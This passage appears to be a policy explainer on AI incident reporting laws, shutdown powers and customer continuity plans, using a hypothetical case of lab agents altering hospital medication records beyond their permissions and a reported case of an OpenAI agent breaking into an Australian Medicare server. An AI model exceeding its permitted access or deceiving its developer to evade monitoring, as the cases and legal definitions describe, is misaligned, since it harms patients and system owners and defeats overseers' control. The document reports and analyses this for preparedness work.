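| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; the article names no route | Only if it leads to one of those harms |
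| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed its safety chapter | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only if it leads to one of those harms |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES, by web portal or QR code; the 24-hour warning goes to any suitable authority, such as the police | No |
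| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which must set up a reporting mechanism | No |
| DORA (since January 2025) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident that affects critical services | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | The firm's financial regulator, by that regulator's electronic channel | Yes, if the effects are large enough |

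The two states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) sets out in four parts:

- tampering with a model's weights, or stealing them, with death or injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
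- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A model that goes offline fits none of these, no matter how many hospitals rely on it. The third part comes closest to the hypothetical case, but neither law defines "loss of control", so the lab's lawyers could argue for hours about whether the term covers agents that exceeded their permissions but stopped when engineers cut them off.

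The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but three of the four definitions of such an incident require that harm has already happened. If agents have altered a medication list but no patient has taken the wrong dose yet, the lab could argue that it has no incident to report. A warning would do the most good at that point, so under the lab's plan, staff should phone the authorities whether or not the law requires it.

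California did not think OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face met its threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

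New York amended the RAISE Act on March 27. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the final version brought key definitions closer to California's but kept the much shorter deadline. New York's 72 hours can also start sooner, because they run from when the lab knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even without a formal finding, while California counts from when the lab discovers the incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

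The EU AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days for these incidents, so a lab can plan around the Code's deadlines. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Act has a separate reporting rule for makers of high-risk systems, which include some medical products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk requirements, so a hospital supplier should check which dates apply to its product.

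Of these laws, only DORA can make an ordinary outage reportable in itself. The incident must affect critical services and normally pass at least two thresholds. The thresholds include more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function and an effect on more than 10% of the service's clients. A bank with a working fallback might stay below both of these.

### The 9:10 shutdown, clock by clock

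Suppose the agents also changed records at a hospital in Dublin, and a bank in Frankfurt uses the same model to check payments for fraud. The lab develops frontier models and has signed the Code. Times are US Eastern, six hours behind Frankfurt.

- **Tuesday, 9:10am:** The lab stops the model. The stop itself starts no clock under the AI laws.
- **9:20am:** The bank notices that its payment checks have failed. DORA's outer limit of 24 hours starts.
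- **9:40am:** The Dublin hospital tells the lab that its medication lists have changed. As far as it knows, nobody is hurt. If the lab treats the changes as a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to report under the Code.
- **11:30am:** The bank's checks have been down for more than two hours, and over a tenth of the clients who use the service can't make payments. The bank classifies the incident as major, so its first report is due at 3:30pm, which is 9:30 at night in Frankfurt.
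- **2:00pm:** The hospital reports that a patient received the wrong dose and is in intensive care. The Code gives the lab 15 days to report serious harm to health. If this was a loss of control, California's 15 days start too. If other patients are still in danger, the lab has until 2pm on Wednesday to tell a suitable authority. Under New York's law, a full report would be due by 2pm on Friday.
- **Friday, 3:30pm:** The bank's second DORA report is due, 72 hours after its first.

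The bank has the earliest deadline, although it did nothing wrong and knows least about the cause. To classify the incident correctly, it needs to know whether the lab stopped the model on purpose, whether the agents touched the bank's data and when service might return. The lab could include these facts in its hourly situation report and send it to every customer with a reporting duty. Otherwise its few available engineers will spend the afternoon answering the same questions from dozens of compliance departments.

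The lab's own deadlines are far too long to organise a response around. The shortest one that clearly applies starts after a patient is in intensive care and allows a day, so a lab could meet every deadline in the table without warning a ward before its next drug round.

### Filing without the usual systems

Staff should still be able to open a regulator's web form when an AI model is unavailable. Filing becomes difficult if the company's login or network has also failed, or if the staff who write these reports rely on an AI assistant to draft them.

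Cal OES's page for SB 53 reports offers a web portal and a QR code, but no phone number or postal address. Both options need an internet connection. The report can be very short because the law requires only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the lab was using the model internally. A lab could keep a half-page paper form with those items and read it out over the phone. The lab should ask Cal OES beforehand which number to call and whether a phoned or hand-delivered report would meet the deadline.

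The 24-hour warning is easier to give by phone because the law doesn't prescribe a form for it. The lab needs the right phone numbers in its offline kit, including those of the police and health authorities wherever its customers could be seriously harmed.

If a technical failure prevents a firm from submitting the first notification on the standard template, Article 19 of DORA requires it to use alternative means. The Frankfurt bank should agree on those means with its regulator in advance, because a duty officer's number could be hard to find at 9:30pm. The European Commission has also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including DORA. That would save firms a lot of repeated form-filling, but it would need a good backup because one failure could block reports to many regulators.

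New York still has time to avoid this weakness. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the online portal that the state opened on November 10 for labs to register. Under the law, the office designs the reporting mechanism, so it could include a phone line.

Filing a report doesn't warn other customers. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may pass reports to other agencies, but the statutes don't require them to tell a hospital that uses the same model. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help officials notice that two states have received reports about the same fault, but the lab would still have to phone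 its customers.

### Voluntary routes

A lab can tell the government about an incident that no law covers. In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the part of CISA that works with industry, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on two tabletop exercises with companies. A company that notices an attack or a weakness fills in a checklist about what happened, which AI systems are involved and what it has done so far. It uses a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, to mark how widely CISA may share the information. CISA then checks the report, combines it with others and warns organisations that may be at risk.

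The playbook covers cybersecurity incidents, so, like NIST's definition, it fits poorly when there is no attacker or unauthorised access. The 9:10 case probably qualifies because the agents changed data they had no permission to change.

Labs have good reasons to check that this route still works before relying on it. The playbook points companies to the legal protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress let lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived that November with a short extension. CISA also lost about a third of its staff during 2025. An email address listed in a January 2025 document may therefore go unanswered at night in December 2026. A lab can test the address by sending a message marked as a test and timing the reply. Its lawyers should also confirm which legal protections are current, or they may delay the first real report while they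 look into it.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 also provides for a clearinghouse. A lab should add it to a PACE plan only after learning which incidents it accepts, who answers outside office hours, and how to reach that person by phone.

On June 30, Anthropic promised to share information about serious jailbreaks with the government faster. The promise applies even if no one is hurt, but it is narrower than either of these routes and wouldn't cover the 9:10 shutdown. It also comes from only one company, which can change it, as it changed its safety policy.

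### Where the Medicare notice stalled

OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the best-documented case of a lab warning a government about the lab's own agent. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses them to build a timeline in Australian Eastern time.

The agent was working inside OpenAI without the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5am on June 19 (still June 18 in the United States), it gained access to the Medicare portal.

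| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI writes to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10, 2:42am | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | To September 11, 2:12pm | 35½ hours |
| Agency staff confirm the weakness | To September 15 | 4 days, including a weekend |
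| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | To about September 19 | About 4 more days |

The whole process took about 92 days, and OpenAI sent nothing for roughly the first nine-tenths of that time. The first 54 days were partly due to the difficulty of detecting the breach, which OpenAI found by looking back through what it called "billions" of agent runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then the company had a written record of the incident.

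OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check what the agent had reached. It told the agency by email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, which would have been reckless to claim on the first day. But it could have sent a two-line warning in August and the findings later. A lab's lawyers may also slow such a notice down, since they could reasonably worry about what the lab might admit in an early email. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses how criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI system accesses someone's data without permission.

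The email probably also caused some of the delay after it arrived. It went to the agency's inbox for public tip-offs and described a "security vulnerability". It also explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run instructions on the server "without a private account or password", had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. But a specialist who reads a tip-off about a weakness naturally starts by checking whether it is real, and the agency's staff did so. On Monday their head of cybersecurity was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

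A clearer opening might have been: "One of our AI agents entered your Medicare statistics server on June 19 without permission. Please phone us now." A phone call would have been better still, because Australia's national cyber agency runs a 24-hour hotline whose staff could have found the right person at Services Australia the same day.

The agency could have been quicker too. News took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute was among the last to know, although it has an obvious reason to be involved when an AI agent breaks into a government server. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. That concern is legitimate, but a joint timetable for public statements, agreed on the first call, would address it much better than a race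 to announce first.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). He had a strong case, although Services Australia has also reported breaches late. Of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years, it reported 117 (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Most of those breaches were different kinds of event from the OpenAI hack, but they suggest that slow notification is common in large organisations, not only AI labs.

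California's reporting rule would probably not have helped if the same thing had happened there, because nobody was hurt and the law's other triggers fit this incident no better than they fit the Hugging Face one. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. To prevent a repeat, that law should require notice when a lab's agent enters someone else's system without permission, and the notice should go to the system's owner as well as a regulator.

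Everyone involved had working AI tools throughout, but the notice stalled because nobody had agreed on whom to call, how soon to call, or what to say. A team can write all of this on a sheet of paper.

### What authorities can do without the lab or its AI

Once the email reached the right people, Services Australia responded quite well without needing OpenAI's help. Analysts at its 24-hour centre worked overnight, and its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in, helped confirm the flaw. Staff began fixing and hardening the system while the investigation continued. The agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

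The agency might learn from its own server logs which files someone had opened, but only OpenAI had the record of what the agent was trying to do, which other systems it had tried and whether copies of the data remained on OpenAI's machines. Hollingworth reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Even an authority that can investigate its own systems needs a quick way to get the lab's logs, in a form its analysts can read without the lab's model.

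Many regulators have fewer resources. New York's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and will take over incident reports in January. The state's attorney general has since created a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Lawyers can punish a lab that failed to report an incident, but regulators also need someone who can understand a report that arrives at 2am and knows which hospital to call.

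California also has to decide what to do with the reports it receives. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats sorting incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also recommends that California make sure labs report enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at Cal OES, which brings at least a little expertise into the state government. Another writer has moved to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI, so governments have to compete with the labs for such people.

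Authorities also use the labs' products. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. An agency that uses it to sort incoming reports, translate notices or summarise logs could lose those tools at the same time as the hospital. It may also be unwise to put a confidential report about a suspect model into that model. Each authority therefore needs its own dependency map. Some tasks are easy to do without AI, and one duty officer can read a short notice if the lab wrote it in plain language. Reading 50,000 lines of agent logs is much harder, so the authority should arrange beforehand for trained analysts, ordinary search tools and perhaps a model from another provider.

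### Powers to stop a model or bring it back

Cal OES can receive and review reports under SB 53, but the law doesn't let it stop a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models. The Commission may first hold a formal dialogue with the provider, so this power is better suited to a lab that refuses to fix a known problem than to the first hour of an incident. In June, the US government got Fable withdrawn within hours by using export controls, which are meant for a different purpose.

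The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on July 23, would create a more direct power. Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The bill isn't law. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

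Some opponents think the bill gives the government too much power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns that officials could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill limits this power to certain emergencies, so the warning is overstated, but the strength of that limit depends on the rule for deciding that an emergency exists. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) raises the more practical objection that lawmakers haven't made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

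An order against "the model" could mean blocking one feature or ending all inference for every customer. Ending all inference could harm hospital patients who were in no danger from the fault. DHS would usually know less than the lab in the first hour, and if it can act only on what the lab tells it, the order adds little when the lab is willing to stop. An order would be most useful when a lab refuses, can't be reached, or has lost control of its systems, although in the last case the lab may be unable to carry it out.

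Requiring labs to keep a working shutdown control is much easier to defend than the power to order its use. A lab needs the control for its own emergencies, and an inspector could ask for a demonstration without stopping the service for everyone. Congress could pass this requirement first and take longer to set the conditions for ordering a shutdown. New York may also require a shutdown control. Spangler reports that Governor Kathy Hochul raised the possibility of requiring a kill switch there.

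A forged DHS order could cut thousands of customers off from a model, so the lab should call DHS back on a printed number before complying with an order. DHS should have someone available to answer that call.

None of the AI laws in the table lets a regulator force a lab to restart a model it has chosen to stop, even if hospitals are suffering without it. That is probably wise, because the lab may have found a danger that officials don't yet understand. But if the government ordered the stop, the lab can't restart the model without the government's agreement. Fable's customers waited almost 19 days for that agreement. A shutdown order should name the official who can lift it, the evidence that person will need, and the date of the first review.

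## How customers keep working without the model

Fable's customers could not speed up its return and could control only how much of their own work stopped in the meantime. The hospital in the invented case has patients to treat at 9:10 with or without the model, so it needs a plan that doesn't rely on a promised return time.

### Making the plan

A customer can make a continuity plan in four steps:

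1. List every process that uses a model, including models inside other companies' products.
2. Give each process a recovery time objective and a minimum service level, which is the smallest part of the work that has to continue.
3. Choose a fallback that can deliver that minimum within that time.
4. Test the fallback on real work, and record how long it took to start and what went wrong.

The second step is likely to cause the most arguments, because every department thinks its own work is urgent. *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers, describes a way to settle these arguments. The planner imagines losing a service for a certain time, asks what harm would follow, and tries longer times until the harm becomes intolerable. The longest tolerable time is the limit, and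 it has to hold at the busiest times too. At this stage the planner ignores how likely the failure is and what might cause it, although the cause will matter when choosing a fallback.

The table gives a plan for the hospital, with illustrative times.

| Process | Recovery time objective | Minimum service | First fallback | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for patients | 5 minutes | Emergencies and consent to treatment | Telephone interpreters | Bilingual staff and printed phrase cards |
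| Updating medication lists | 2 hours, or the next drug round if sooner | Every change for patients on the wards | Nurses enter changes, and a second nurse checks them | Paper charts |
| Summarising notes | 4 hours | New patients and those going to surgery | Doctors read the notes | A model on the hospital's own machines |
| Sorting referrals | 1 day | Suspected cancer and other urgent cases | Fixed rules that look for certain words | Clerks |
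| Drafting routine letters | 5 days | None | Wait | Standard templates |

A two-hour objective gives staff much less than two hours to switch. If they need 40 minutes to notice that the model has failed and 20 to agree on what to do, only one hour remains. The nurses take over the medication lists because the lab's agents may have damaged them, and a second model with the same access could damage them again. The letters deliberately have no immediate fallback, because nobody is harmed if they go out next week and the clerks will be free to help with the referrals.

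The hospital could test a manual fallback by using it for one morning and counting the tasks staff finish and the mistakes they make. A second provider is easier to test continuously. If the hospital sends it 2% of ordinary requests every day, staff will soon notice when the account has expired or the instructions no longer work.

### Four fallbacks compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that the customer has prepared each fallback in advance.

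| Fallback | Speed | Quality | Cost | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Minutes | Close to normal on tasks the customer has tested | Low while idle; higher with reserved capacity | A shared cloud host or network; a rush of other customers; a government order that covers both providers |
| Self-hosted open-weight model, which the customer downloads and runs itself | Minutes if it is already running, hours if not | Often good enough for summaries and sorting; weaker on hard tasks | High, for hardware and people who can maintain it | Loss of power or hardware; rented machines in the cloud that failed; a flaw that nobody has patched |
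| Fixed rules | Seconds | Predictable on the cases they cover, no help with the rest | Low, apart from the time to write and update them | Rules that are out of date; failure of the software that runs them |
| People | Minutes to days, depending on who is at work | Best for unusual cases; worse when tired or out of practice | Highest per task | Too few staff; lost skills; no access to the records they need |

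For most office work, a second provider is probably the first fallback to set up, because it can do nearly all the same tasks. But instructions that staff refined for one model may give different results on another. For example, a hospital's second model might leave allergies out of a summary unless the instructions ask for them, so the hospital should test the model before it needs it.

A self-hosted model doesn't depend on the labs, but many customers would run it on machines rented from a large cloud company that may also host the lab's model. An outage at that company could take down both models, so a customer should check where each one runs before paying for the backup.

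Fixed rules are cruder, but staff can predict what the rules will do. A bank that loses its AI fraud checker could hold every payment above £5,000 to a new recipient until a person has checked it. This rule would delay some genuine payments and miss small frauds, but it would start within seconds and run on almost any computer. It would also work just as well if the AI was still running but nobody trusted it. The bank could then bring in a second provider after 15 minutes and have people review the held payments.

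A second provider isn't worth buying for some customers. At 99.5% availability, a provider is down for about 44 hours a year. A marketing agency that loses $200 of work per hour of downtime would lose about $8,800 a year, too little to justify a $30,000 backup. At $5,000 an hour, the same outages would cost about $219,000.

### What a second provider adds

Suppose a customer has two providers, each available 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent. Each is down 0.5% of the time, so the time when both are down is:

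*0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 13 minutes a year*

Suppose that a fault in something both providers use, such as a network company, takes them down together 0.1% of the time. That is 8.8 hours a year, or almost nine with the independent failures included. The shared fault adds little to each provider's ordinary downtime, but it makes the customer's time without either provider about 40 times as long. The second provider is still well worth having if it cuts 44 hours to nine, but the customer shouldn't plan on 13 minutes, especially after three providers failed on the same morning in September.

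Shared faults may be hard to find because contracts with two labs don't show whether both rely on the same supplier. *SoK* warns that a compromised supplier can put otherwise independent organisations at risk together. The customer can ask each lab where it runs its models and which network and login companies it depends on, though the lab may not answer fully.

The calculation also assumes switching takes no time. If the first provider's 44 hours of downtime are spread over 40 outages and each switch takes 15 minutes, the customer loses another ten hours a year to switching. For this customer, automating the switch would save about as much time as removing the shared fault.

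Uptime percentages may also give the customer very little information about suspensions. Fable's suspension lasted roughly as long as the total downtime over ten years at 99.5% uptime. A second provider is much more valuable during a suspension, unless the government's order covers its models too.

### When everyone switches at once

A fallback provider that worked in a test may be overloaded in a real outage, when other customers switch to it too. Suppose one provider handles 40% of all AI traffic and fails, and its customers move to the other providers in proportion to those providers' size. The others handled 60% of the traffic and now have to handle all of it, so their load rises by two thirds. If they normally use 70% of their capacity, they would now need about 117% of it. They would have to slow down or refuse some requests, or they might fail too.

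The remaining providers could absorb the whole surge only if they normally ran at 60% of capacity or less, which would be expensive because many of their computers would be idle on most days. A customer can pay one of them to reserve capacity, but would need to check that the contract guarantees it during another provider's outage.

Minimum service levels help here as well. If the displaced customers sent only half their usual work to the remaining providers, the load on those providers would rise by one third, to 93% of capacity. No customer can make the others cut back, but a hospital that needs only its emergency translations is more likely to get them through than one that tries to move everything. Its staff can set a limit on other uses beforehand.

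### Doing the work by hand

People are the last fallback in most plans, and their capacity is the easiest to overestimate. Suppose a customer service desk receives 10,000 requests a day, of which AI closes 8,000 and staff close 2,000. If the AI is unavailable for three days and staff keep working at their usual rate, 24,000 requests pile up. Once the AI is back and handling its usual share of new requests, staff who can close 500 old ones a day on top of their normal work will need 48 days to clear the backlog.

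More staff would help, but if each person closes 50 requests a day, the desk has 40 people and would need 200 to keep up without AI. The AI may have been handling the easier requests, so the desk might need fewer than 200, but still far more than most employers could find in three days.

The restored AI might clear the backlog much faster than people could, if it has spare capacity and the requests are still relevant. The desk shouldn't count on this after a suspension. If the model gave wrong answers before the lab stopped it, staff may also have to reopen requests it had marked closed.

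Keeping requests out of the backlog is much easier. If a web page and a recorded message can answer 5,000 of the routine questions each day, such as when a parcel will arrive, only 3,000 requests a day are left over. After three days the backlog is 9,000, which takes 18 days to clear.

The desk should decide beforehand what to stop. It should first stop automatic actions that nobody can supervise, because staff would later have to find and undo any mistakes. Next, it should stop jobs that people do only because AI made them easy, such as writing a summary of every phone call. It can then postpone work that loses little by waiting, such as routine account reviews. It should keep a person available for requests involving danger, serious loss of money or a legal deadline.

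Staff also need a way to find those urgent requests. The desk has enough people to handle only a fifth of the normal volume, so it has to pick out the 2,000 most important requests each day, and the AI may have been doing that sorting. Starting each call or form with a single question about whether anyone is in danger would be a crude replacement, but it could be ready immediately.

### What happens when hospitals lose their records

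Very little research measures what happens when an organisation loses an AI model. The best-studied comparison is a hospital losing its electronic health record, the system staff use to keep notes, order tests and prescribe medicines. Hospitals usually go back to paper when this happens, and several studies have measured the effects.

The clearest results come from three Swedish emergency departments that lost the same record system for 96 hours in November 2017. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) includes data from before, during and after the failure, because the researchers had already planned to measure workload around a 44-hour software upgrade when the new version broke down. The departments used the same paper forms but tracked patients differently.

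| Hospital | Replacement for the patient tracker | Extra staff | Median stay before and after | Median stay during downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | A digital list on the local network, with a whiteboard in reserve | A doctor, a nurse and an assistant nurse | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | None | One junior doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | A whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, only to assess new arrivals | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

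Patients at Norrköping stayed 76 minutes longer, and occupancy rose from 0.71 to 1.59 patients per bed. The small difference at Motala could be chance. Motala may have fared better because of its whiteboard, or because it was the smallest department and staff could see most of it at a glance. Wretborn and colleagues say an observational study can't separate these causes, but a whiteboard is cheap enough that a hospital hardly needs stronger evidence before buying one.

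Staff were under more strain even though waits were shorter. The share of staff ratings indicating a high workload rose from 22.9% to 41% at Motala and from 28.5% to 38.4% at Linköping. Norrköping was too stretched to collect ratings. These departments had known about the upgrade for more than a month and had just used their backup routines, so an unprepared hospital might do worse. The new version had failed because the servers were too small for it. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but the organisation turned it down for lack of resources.

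In 2016 a large hospital in England lost its electronic pathology system, which handled about 2,000 samples a day, for three weeks. Two to five months later, Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021, *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*) interviewed nine people there and held a focus group with seven junior doctors. The hospital had no agreed crisis plan and at first underestimated how long the failure would last. Its laboratory could not process the usual number of samples by hand, so managers told doctors to request only urgent tests. They also cancelled planned operations that might need a blood transfusion, and used a flow chart to decide which others could go ahead.

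The hospital's own review found that no patient came to harm, but in interviews, a pathologist described a patient who had received unnecessary treatment after the usual computer checks on samples were lost. Junior doctors also believed that some patients had been given fluids they didn't need. Senior doctors were mostly untroubled, and several said they had trained when far fewer tests were available. The study had only 16 participants, so it can't measure how common either experience was. But it suggests that a fallback may rely on skills that only older staff have, and an employer could lose those skills when those staff retire.

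Ratwani, a researcher at the US hospital group MedStar, reports that laboratory tests were delayed by an average of 20 minutes during downtime, with a range of 8 to 36 minutes. In *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) checked the paper drug charts of 47 critical-care patients in London against their electronic prescriptions after an unplanned failure. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts at the time, but not consistently.

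Safety reports suggest where to put the checks. Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, describes a study of 76 reports linked to downtime over three years at a large US health system. About half involved the laboratory, 14.5% involved giving medicines, and the biggest problem was identifying patients correctly. Staff don't report every error, so the count is incomplete. Still, the hospital in the invented case would be sensible to have a second person check the patient's name and date of birth on every handwritten medication change.

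Planned downtime can serve as a drill. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its main system for about 90 minutes, starting at 2am. Staff looked up records with one prepared tool and prescribed with another. They issued 22 prescriptions, and carrying one out took just under 19 minutes on average. A test like this shows staff whether they can log in to the backup, though a night-time outage with advance notice is much easier to handle than a breakdown on a Monday morning.

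When the system returns, someone has to copy the paper records into it. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, an interview study in Austria, identifies a risk of matching samples to the wrong patient when records move between paper and computer. It recommends a structured check of the records afterwards and a named person who decides whether work can proceed.

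*EHR Downtime* (2017), from AMC PSO, a patient safety organisation linked to Harvard, also gives hospitals a task force's general guidelines, based on research and expert agreement. But Ratwani considers downtime procedures underdeveloped and the research thin. One reason for the thin research is that the systems that would normally record the delays are the ones that have failed.

### How losing a model is different

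Losing an AI summarising tool should usually do less damage to a hospital than the Swedish record-system breakdown did, because doctors can still open the notes and read them. High-volume work is harder to continue without a model. Staff can record the same facts on paper as on a screen, but paper forms can't replace a model that answers 8,000 customers a day.

Earlier records are also harder to trust after an AI incident. When a record system returns after a server failure, staff can usually rely on what they entered before it stopped. In the invented case, the hospital also has to check the agents' earlier entries, which could take more staff than running the fallback.

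Record systems also tend to fail in one hospital or region, so neighbours can lend staff or accept patients. An AI provider's customers lose service together and may compete for the same interpreters, temporary workers and rival models. The 2024 CrowdStrike failure is closer to an AI provider's outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect disruption at 759 US hospitals, affecting almost 1,100 services. More than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the study is better evidence of how widely a common-cause failure can spread than of harm to patients.

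AI customers get more chances to practise working through outages than hospital staff do. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites a hospital in Salt Lake City whose information system was down for about 13 hours a year, less than half the downtime implied by the reported uptime of ChatGPT or Claude.

### What UK banks have to do

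UK banks and insurers already have to plan this way. The PRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A firm must identify its important business services, which are services to outsiders whose failure could threaten the firm itself, its policyholders or the financial system. If a bank can't make payments without its AI fraud checker, the checker is part of the payment service and has to be resilient too, even though it isn't an important business service on its own.

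For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can accept. The tolerance must include a length of time and can include a volume, such as the number of failed payments. The firm then sets recovery time objectives for the people and technology behind the service. If payments can be down for at most four hours, the fraud checker might need to be back within two, to leave time to process the queued payments.

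Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. They must map what each service needs, including suppliers and the suppliers' own subcontractors, and test whether they could cope without it. The board has to approve the tolerances. JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms* adds that regulators expect a firm to tell them if it fails to stay within a tolerance. This expectation is separate from the EU's reporting deadlines under DORA.

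Two parts of the rules suit AI particularly well. A service running on unreliable data doesn't count as within its tolerance, so a bank can't stay within tolerance by keeping a faulty model online. The PRA also accepts that suspending a service may sometimes do less harm than continuing it, and it doesn't want firms to restart a service badly just to meet a deadline.

A bank remains responsible if its AI supplier fails, and contracts for important outsourcing should require both sides to have contingency plans and test them. The PRA accepts that some power or telecoms failures are too extreme to plan for, but since September 3 a bank would have a weaker case for saying the same about losing every major AI provider at once.

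The rules leave the choice of fallback to the firm, which seems right, since a small insurer and a large bank need different ones. The weakness is that much depends on how honestly each firm picks its scenarios. The PRA tries to counter this by asking firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to fail, and to explain the results.

### How dependent UK finance has become

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning most important, the share was 53%, up from 35%.

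That 53% is a share of systems, not of firms. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, notes that only about 7% of systems had the top rating, compared with 16% in 2024, and that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey. A few large firms could therefore shift the percentages considerably. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services the AI survey* (2026) explains that the survey was voluntary, and the regulators warn against direct comparisons with earlier years. The survey closed on 31 July, so the answers came after the Fable suspension but before the September outages.

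The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three had 73% of cloud provision but only 44% of models. If that pattern still holds, a bank could fairly easily choose two different labs and still find both running on the same cloud. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) raises a similar concern, that AI is linking financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

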